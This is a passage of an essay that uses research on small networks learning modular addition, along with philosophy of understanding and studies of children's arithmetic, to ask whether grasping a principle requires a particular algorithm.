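A learner with the right rule but too little memory should also fail in a predictable way. He and Wu tested this on a machine that reverses strings of random bits and whose memory positions repeat after L steps. When a string has n bits and n is greater than L, the machine should retrieve n − L of the bits from the wrong position. Each of those has a 50% chance of matching the correct bit, so accuracy should be (L + ½(n − L))/n, or 80% for L = 60 and n = 100. Measured accuracy differed from the formula by 0.27 percentage points on average.

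### New moduli, other groups and more summands

Most of the small networks can't be tested on a new modulus, because they have exactly p input tokens and p possible answers. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) used a set-up that allows such a test. It trained transformers on sequences in which each number is the previous one multiplied by a constant, plus another constant, modulo m. The models also predicted sequences for moduli absent from training. They found the prime factors of m and represented numbers by several smaller remainders, much as the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem would suggest. This principle applies to moduli in general, and training on a single modulus doesn't require a network to learn it.

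Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, build relabelling into the task. Each token's meaning changes from one sequence to the next, so a fixed circle of tokens would be useless, and the model has to infer the meaning from the other facts in the sequence. The transformers reached near-perfect accuracy and extended to groups they hadn't trained on. Todd and colleagues isolated three mechanisms. One computes ab by copying the answer for ba, another recognises the identity, and a third narrows the possible answers by tracking which elements belong to the group. Unlike a Clock network, which captures one group in detail, these models capture laws that hold across many groups.

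Adding more than two numbers would, in principle, distinguish Clock from Pizza. Clock adds angles, so it could handle a third number with one more rotation. But Pizza averages points, and the average of three points doesn't determine the sum. Modulo 12, 2 + 2 + 2 and 0 + 0 + 6 both equal 6, yet the average lies at 60° for the first and 0° for the second. The mirror symmetry Pizza relies on holds only for pairs. The test has to present all three numbers at once, because a network with a stored table of pairwise sums could also add three numbers if its first answer were fed back in as an input.

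*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theory of maximum margins to any number of summands and finds that waves remain the best solution. Each network in that analysis has a fixed number of inputs, though, so the result doesn't show that a network trained to add two numbers could add three. He and Wu's machine comes closer, since it trained on expressions modulo 5 with up to twenty symbols and stayed accurate up to length 500. This task needs only a finite set of internal states, so the machine can keep repeating the same small step.

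Work on large moduli has mostly tested scale. In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add up to 128 numbers with moduli up to 974,269, and tested each model on the same modulus and number of summands as in training. For part of the training, the target was the sum modulo a multiple of the real modulus, which keeps some of the count of full turns that a single circle discards. In the largest setting, with a million training examples, 97.0% of answers differed from the correct one by at most 5% of the modulus, compared with about 10% for guessing. The paper's abstract gives the same figure for 64 numbers and 100,000 examples. Exact accuracy was lower, at 53.8% for 64 numbers modulo 433.

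In these large-modulus runs, Kikuchi and colleagues gave the models numbers already placed on a circle in counting order, so the relabelling argument doesn't apply.

Another possible test is to train an addition network on a related operation such as subtraction. A Clock would only need to mirror b's circle. Sager and colleagues found that some addition networks learned subtraction faster than new networks did, but much of the benefit came from idle neurons.

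### Carrying

In ordinary column addition, each digit of the answer is a sum modulo 10, and the carry records whether that sum wrapped round, which modular addition alone discards. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, trained small recurrent networks, with as few as three hidden units, on three-digit sums in bases 3 to 5. The networks received one column at a time, units first, and applied the same weights to each. They were almost perfect on six-digit sums and still accurate, though less so, on ten-digit ones.

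This is good evidence that a network can learn a step that works beyond its training examples. However, the researchers helped considerably by lining up the columns and choosing a network that reuses its weights.

Any number that shares no factor with the base can serve as the carry, not just 1. In base 3, for example, one can carry 2 if the numerals run 0, 2, 1, so that counting goes 00, 02, 01, 20, 22, 21, 10, 12, 11. When the digits had no built-in order, there was no reason for one of these carries to be easier to learn than another. Dawes and colleagues then gave neighbouring digits similar embeddings. In base 5, networks whose digits were in counting order learned to carry 1 or 4 faster, and networks whose digits ran 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 learned to carry 2 or 3 faster. These results fit the relabelling argument and show that a small change to the embeddings is enough to make some carries easier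 to learn than others.

Some carrying rules work only for numbers up to a certain length. Base 4 has 16 rules that are valid for two-digit numbers. One of them fails at three digits, where (1 + 2) + 3 and 1 + (2 + 3) give different results. Dawes and colleagues compare this to Kripke's puzzle and argue that the axioms of group theory determine the proper extension, though they concede that stating one's axioms may not solve the sceptic's regress.

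Success on longer numbers doesn't always show that a network has learned a general rule. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) analyses modular addition of numbers written in digits, assuming unlimited training. If the modulus divides a power of ten, a transformer can extend perfectly to longer numbers. Modulo 100, for example, only the last two digits matter, so the model can ignore the rest. Modulo 7, every digit affects the answer. A thousands digit contributes 6 times its value and a ten-thousands digit 4 times, but a model trained on four-digit numbers has no training examples with a ten-thousands digit. The analysis predicts that transformers will struggle with longer numbers in such cases, at least if they label each position separately.

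Barman and colleagues tested language models on a column-addition rule stated in the prompt and asked for every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct sequence of states. At 35 digits its accuracy was 39%. The five-digit results show that a right answer isn't evidence that the model carried out the stated rule, though it may have reached the sum by another sound method.

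### The case that there is only a finite function

A sceptic can argue that small networks capture no principle. A network trained modulo 59 computes a function with only 3,481 cases and can't accept a sixtieth token. It also has ample room to store every answer in a table, since embeddings of 128 numbers per token contain 7,552 numbers in total. "Adds angles" would then be only a convenient description, and researchers could find others if they allowed flexible enough translations between the network and an algorithm. On this view, *Fourier Circuits* goes too far when it takes the circle method to indicate "an inherent comprehension of modular arithmetic".

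A network can capture a principle even if it covers only a finite range of cases. Clock arithmetic with twelve hours has only 144 sums, but a rule can still connect them. A network captures that rule if its answers depend on one another in the way the rule requires. However, a network trained on a single modulus doesn't capture modular arithmetic in general, and the relabelling argument shows that it doesn't even capture the ordinary order of the numbers.

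The network that Nanda and colleagues followed through training went from storing answers to computing them with a periodic mechanism. This change shows up in both the weights and the held-out answers. The function the network had to fit on the training pairs stayed the same throughout, so describing what the network learned as "only a finite function" misses the change.

Researchers could test this further by giving a network inputs that don't correspond to any token. On a single twelve-hour circle, a point at 105° is halfway between 3 and 4, and one at 135° is halfway between 4 and 5. Clock adds the angles to get 240°, the position of 8, and Pizza gets the same angle by doubling the midpoint's 120°. If a trained network's logits also peaked at 8, its method would extend to inputs that no table of tokens contains.

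## Whether grasping a principle requires one particular algorithm

A Clock network and a Pizza network can both get every sum modulo 59 right. If grasping modular addition requires the Clock algorithm, the Pizza network doesn't grasp it, which seems arbitrary when both networks give the same answers. But if any correct procedure is enough, a stored table of all 3,481 sums also counts as grasping modular addition, which seems wrong because the table only stores the rule's results.

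Grasping a principle might require a certain kind of mechanism, though no particular one. It might be an ability that many mechanisms can support. Each algorithm might give a network a different grasp of addition. Or the word "grasp" might add nothing once we know how a network works.

### A compact circuit in place of stored facts

Beckmann and Queloz hold that the mechanism matters. They start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models by what a model connects.

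1. Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has an internal feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced this feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.
2. State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco, and sometimes keeps those facts up to date. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, keeps an internal record of the discs on the board. When researchers altered the record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.
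3. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. A model reaches it when a compact circuit that works out the answers replaces memorised ones.

Their main example of principled understanding is the p = 113 network that Nanda and colleagues studied. They argue that it meets the usual philosophical conditions for understanding. Its circuit relies on facts of geometry, handles many sums with one rule, replaces a store of separate answers and works on sums that weren't in the training data.

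None of these conditions involves rotation, so Pizza seems to meet them as well. The direction of a midpoint identifies the sum, and one procedure based on that fact covers thousands of sums. Requiring a pure Clock would also cast doubt on the leading example of principled understanding, the network of Nanda and colleagues, because its attention supplied only some of the products that Clock needs.

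Beckmann and Queloz, however, count a compact, general mechanism as principled understanding only if it also connects facts. An induction head, for example, is a pair of attention heads that completes repeated text. After "Michael Jordan" has appeared once, it predicts "Jordan" the next time "Michael" appears. It works equally well on random symbols, but it doesn't qualify because it doesn't connect any facts.

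It is also unclear how to measure compactness. Three circles for 59 tokens take 354 numbers, six coordinates per token, plus the weights of the neurons. That is far fewer than 3,481 stored answers. But Sager and colleagues found that roughly the same computation can occupy very different numbers of neurons, and a network hardly seems to grasp a rule less well because it uses more neurons. A better measure would be the number of separate facts the procedure has to store.

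Beckmann and Queloz also count weight decay in the network's favour, because it pushes training towards simple solutions. But Gromov's networks, both trained and hand-built, used similar waves without weight decay. Weight decay may explain why a circuit formed, but it seems a poor test of whether the finished circuit captures the rule.

### Right answers from a lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that giving good answers isn't enough for intelligence. He imagines programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. A machine stores the list and, after each remark, finds a conversation that begins the same way and types its next line. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.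 He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

Block's argument is about intelligence in general, but it also applies to addition. Suppose someone runs a Clock network on all 3,481 pairs and saves the answers in a table. The table is as accurate as the network, but it only stores what the network computed.

Block claims that at least one kind of process, looking up stored replies, rules out intelligence, but he doesn't conclude that intelligence requires one particular kind of processing. He also imagines Martians who behave as we do, but whose minds differ from ours as one engineering design differs from another. One design might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another first translates them into a logical notation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent because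 of such a difference.

That is enough to escape the dilemma. One can deny that a table grasps addition without choosing between Clock and Pizza.

Block says the table lacks "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of general principles of learning and problem-solving, and admits that he can't say much more. For sums, we can be more specific. The entries in a table are independent, so deleting the entry for 10 + 3 leaves 11 + 2 intact. A Clock or Pizza network uses the same weights for many sums, so damage to those weights causes a pattern of errors, like Model A's errors on a single circle.

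Size is a weaker objection to tables. The list of conversations would be impossibly long, but Block replies that his machine only has to be conceivable. A table of sums modulo 59 is small for two numbers but would need 205,379 entries for three and about 5 × 10¹⁷ for ten, so a rule saves more storage as the task grows. However, even the small table for two numbers doesn't capture the rule.

A network that doesn't store answers may still not grasp addition. Block describes a computer that simulates every particle in a philosopher's body and types whatever the philosopher would type. He thinks it is only computing the paths of particles, not doing philosophy. A sceptic could likewise say that a Clock network computes cosines and doesn't add. But the cases differ because rotations by multiples of 1/59 of a turn combine exactly as numbers add modulo 59. Each rotation therefore corresponds to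 a number, and each combination of rotations to a sum, whereas the path of a single particle doesn't correspond to any step in a philosophical argument.

### Grasp as an ability

Some philosophers define understanding by what a person can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) summarises Alison Hills's account, which uses the example of giving to charity. Someone may accept on another person's word that giving is right because we owe help to the very needy, but only dimly grasp how that duty supports the conclusion. Hills says understanding also requires "cognitive control", the ability to work with that connection and draw various inferences from it.

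Other accounts also tie understanding to abilities. A mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of one she has never seen and predict what will happen if a part changes. *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) treats grasp of a property as the ability to recognise instances of it.

Different mechanisms can support the same ability. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in the 1960s with the example of pain. A person and an octopus could both be in pain despite having very different nervous systems, so pain can't be identical to one type of human brain state. Similarly, a mechanical calculator adds with gears, an electronic one with logic circuits, and a person can use pencil and paper. If grasping addition is an ability, neither Clock nor Pizza should be necessary for it.

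Multiple realisation shows that no single mechanism is necessary, but some mechanisms may still be insufficient. Defenders of the ability account could try to exclude lookup tables by requiring more than correct sums. Someone who understands why 10 + 3 is 1 on a twelve-hour clock should also be able to work out that adding 4 to 10 gives 2, and that 10 + 3 would be 3 on a ten-hour clock.

A small network trained only to add modulo 12 can't answer either question, whether it runs Clock or Pizza. Beckmann and Queloz would call its understanding crystallised (fixed in training) rather than fluid (able to find a new principle when a new kind of problem arises). They count crystallised understanding as real but limited.

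The test still doesn't exclude lookup tables. A table of every sum for every modulus up to 59 has 70,210 entries, and another 70,210 would cover subtraction. The combined table would contain the answers to both clock questions. Any finite list of questions has the same problem, because someone could add the answers to the table.

One could instead require an ability to continue without limit, as a person with a rule for column addition seems able to do. But people run out of time and memory too. Block points out that we can credit people with an unlimited capacity only by setting aside these limits and describing how the rest of the mind would work without them. The ability account therefore needs facts about how each one works to distinguish a person who has a rule from a very large lookup table.

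### Two proofs and two algorithms

Mathematicians often value a second proof of a theorem because it can show a different reason why the theorem is true. For example, one proof that the numbers from 1 to 4 add up to 10 pairs them into 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both equal 5. Another counts the handshakes when five people all shake hands with each other. The first person shakes four hands, the next has three left to shake, and so on, which gives 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 handshakes. We can also count them by noting that each of the five people shakes four hands, which makes 20, and halving this because it counts every handshake twice, which gives 10.

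Each proof helps with different further problems, so two people who each know one of them know the same theorem but can do different things with it. Pairing works for any evenly spaced list, so 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 is two pairs that each sum to 18, or 36. The handshake proof doesn't help with that list, but it shows how to count the pairs of people in a group of any size.

Similarly, Clock extends more easily to a third number, while Pizza keeps information that Clock discards. On the twelve-hour circle, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is 0.26 from the centre, and only numbers five hours apart have a midpoint at that distance. A later layer could therefore compute the gap between the two numbers from Pizza's midpoint, but not from Clock's point for the sum.

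One objection is that Clock and Pizza may just represent the same principle in two ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. A map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle, and the layout of the streets is the object. On this reading, Clock and Pizza are two maps of one cyclic group. This describes what they share well, but a street map and a subway map of the same city are useful for different journeys, so the choice of vehicle can affect what someone is able to work out.

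But if each algorithm gives its own kind of grasp, it is hard to say how many kinds there are. Trained networks fall at many points between Clock and Pizza, and there may be no precise line between algorithms. The view is more plausible if we count only differences that affect what a network could do next. Otherwise any small difference between two sets of weights would make a new kind of grasp.

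### Doing without the word

Suppose researchers know which circles a network uses, how its neurons combine them, and which sums it gets wrong when a circle is missing. It is hard to see what they would learn from also being told that the network grasps addition, since this would not help them predict any more of its answers.

Philosophers of science have had similar doubts about understanding. Carl Hempel distrusted the notion because a poor explanation can produce the same feeling of insight as a good one. Michael Friedman replied that knowledge also has a psychological side, since it requires belief, yet few people think this makes it merely subjective. Henk de Regt later distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself. A small network presumably has no such feeling, so Hempel's worry hardly applies to it.

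A more recent argument gives the sceptic better support. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa hold that understanding needs no special abilities beyond those already involved in ordinary knowledge. Knowing that a traffic light is red, for example, requires being able to respond when it changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". If they are right, "grasp" may not name anything distinctive, though neither rejects understanding itself.

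The sceptic's case is strongest for small networks, whose mechanisms researchers can largely describe, and weaker when we compare systems whose mechanisms are different or unknown. A teacher who says that a child has grasped carrying predicts that the child will get new sums right, without knowing what happens in the child's brain. The sceptic could replace "grasps" with "generalises", but the teacher means that the child will work out the new sums, and a lookup table that happened to include them would also get them right.

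### How people add

Most people asked to add 10 and 3 on a clock either count round the face or get 13 and subtract 12. Subtracting 12 is neither the Clock algorithm nor the Pizza algorithm. If grasping modular addition required the Clock algorithm, people who subtract 12 wouldn't grasp it, which is a good reason to reject the requirement.

People also switch methods. The psychologist Robert Siegler, who studied children's arithmetic from the 1980s onwards, found that each child usually has several ways of adding. For 3 + 5, a child may count out both numbers and then count everything from 1 to 8, start at 5 and count on three more, or remember the answer. For 9 + 6, an older child may work out 10 + 5 instead. The same child may use different methods for the same sum on different days.

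Siegler also showed that averages can hide this variety. Earlier researchers had found that children's average response times fitted a single method, counting on from the larger number. In 1987 he reported that the averages still fitted this method well, although the children said they had used it on only a minority of sums. The metrics that Zhong and colleagues averaged over whole networks could hide variety in a similar way.

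Siegler and Kevin Crowley (1994) went on to study how children judge methods. Five-year-olds who didn't yet add by counting on from the larger number still rated this method as smart, and smarter than an invalid one. They could recognise a good procedure before they used it themselves. This is hard to explain if their grasp of addition consisted in running one particular procedure, but it fits rather well with the view that to grasp a principle is to recognise it.

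Users of a mental abacus raise the opposite problem. They learn on a physical abacus and later picture the beads. On the Japanese version, each column has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. To add 8 to 7, the user starts with the five-bead and two single beads in the units column. There aren't enough beads left in that column to add 8, so the user adds one bead in the tens column and removes the two single beads from the units. That leaves one ten and the five-bead, or 15.

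An abacus user can add 8 by adding one in the column to the left and taking two away from the current column, because 8 is 10 − 2. One user may know this reason, while another may have learned only the moves. Both can make the same moves and get the same answers, but only the first can explain the rule or adapt it to an abacus for another base. In base 8, for example, adding 6 would mean adding one on the left and taking away two.

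The children seem to share one grasp of addition while using several algorithms. The two abacus users run the same algorithm, but only one knows why its rule works. So running a particular algorithm seems neither necessary nor sufficient for grasping the principle. Mechanism may still matter, because the user who knows why the rule works presumably has some further mechanism that connects the bead movements to 10 − 2, and a description of the movements alone leaves it out.

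Adults also seem to remember many single-digit sums, and the school method for long sums uses those memories at every column. So using a table of stored answers inside a larger procedure isn't evidence against grasping the principle. Grasp depends on whether the procedure that uses the table connects the sums.

### Several methods at once

Language models combine methods too. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a memorised last digit. Beckmann and Queloz see such mixtures as a departure from human understanding. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorised text to general circuits, that run side by side with little central control.

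They cite an experiment by Merullo and colleagues as systematic evidence. The researchers looked for weights that, when changed slightly, raise a model's error on many different inputs, which suggests that many tasks share those weights. Removing the other, more specialised weights made the model worse at reciting memorised text and recalling facts, but largely spared its logical reasoning.

Other mechanisms in such a mixture can interfere with a good one. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models that had a circuit that correctly followed the form of a logical argument, but also had mechanisms that responded to whether the content was plausible. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than a valid one about apples being fruits. Psychologists have long known that people make this kind of mistake. Beckmann and Queloz grant that people also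 rely on shortcuts, but argue that people can override them and look for fewer principles that explain more.

The number of methods a network uses can't be the main obstacle to principled understanding. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds the scores from five circles, and Beckmann and Queloz call this a glimpse of the mixture found in larger models. If combining scores ruled out principled understanding, this network wouldn't have it, even though it is their best example.

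A combination of different kinds of method can also capture a principle. Even if one part estimates the sum and the other looks up its last digit, the combination relies on a general fact about addition, which is that a last digit and a close enough estimate together determine any sum.

The comparison with children suggests that control over the method matters more. A child usually chooses one method for a given sum, and can often try another if the answer looks wrong. Researchers could look for similar control in a model by making Claude 3.5 Haiku use the stored entry for 9 + 9 instead of the one for 6 + 9 while it adds 36 and 59. The last digit would become 8, and the number ending in 8 that is closest to the model's estimate of 92 is 88. A person who got 88 could notice that an even number plus an odd number must be odd, and start again. A model that did the same would be able to use one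 principle to correct its use of another.

It is less clear how much weight to give a model's account of its method, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's unsupported claim to have carried a 1. Linda Zagzebski connects understanding with the ability to give reasons, while Stephen Grimm allows that someone can understand something without being able to put it into words. People also misjudge what they understand, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that they often think they know how a helicopter or bicycle works when they don't. The mismatch between Haiku's account and its method is therefore good evidence that the model lacks insight into the method, but does little to show that the method lacks a principle.

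### What each view would have to give up

Anyone who says that grasping a principle requires the right kind of mechanism has to define that kind broadly enough to include Clock, Pizza, column addition and counting on one's fingers. They also have to accept that right answers alone never establish whether someone grasps the principle, even when that someone is a person. The networks without clean circles, whose methods are still largely unknown, could be an important test. If some of them used a patchwork of local rules that together covered every sum, someone who holds this view would have to deny that those networks grasp the principle or stop requiring a compact circuit.

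People who define grasping a principle as an ability must either accept that a large enough lookup table grasps it or add a condition about how the answers are produced. They should expect networks that add equally well to do about equally well on closely related tasks. Researchers could test this by freezing Model A and Model B and training only a new output layer on each to report how far apart a and b are. They would need to test several networks of each kind, since one pair could differ by chance. If both kinds learned the new task equally well, the difference between their algorithms would matter less.

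A consistent gap would support the view that each algorithm gives a different kind of grasp. But that view implies that there are no sharp boundaries between some kinds of grasp, and it depends on what Model B does, which is unsettled. If the single-circle experiments showed that Model B runs Pizza with some corrections, the best-known pair of networks would no longer be an example of two different ways of grasping addition.

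People who would drop the word "grasp" have to explain what a teacher is judging when nobody knows the mechanism. Their position would also be weaker if a measure of grasp made useful predictions across different designs. To test this, researchers could delete a few weights at a time from many kinds of network and score how closely the resulting errors follow the structure of addition. If networks with high scores later learned subtraction faster, even after controlling for accuracy, idle neurons and the type of algorithm, "grasp" would name a property not covered by the labels Clock and Pizza. If the scores predicted nothing beyond what could be predicted from the mechanism, those who would drop the word would have the better case.
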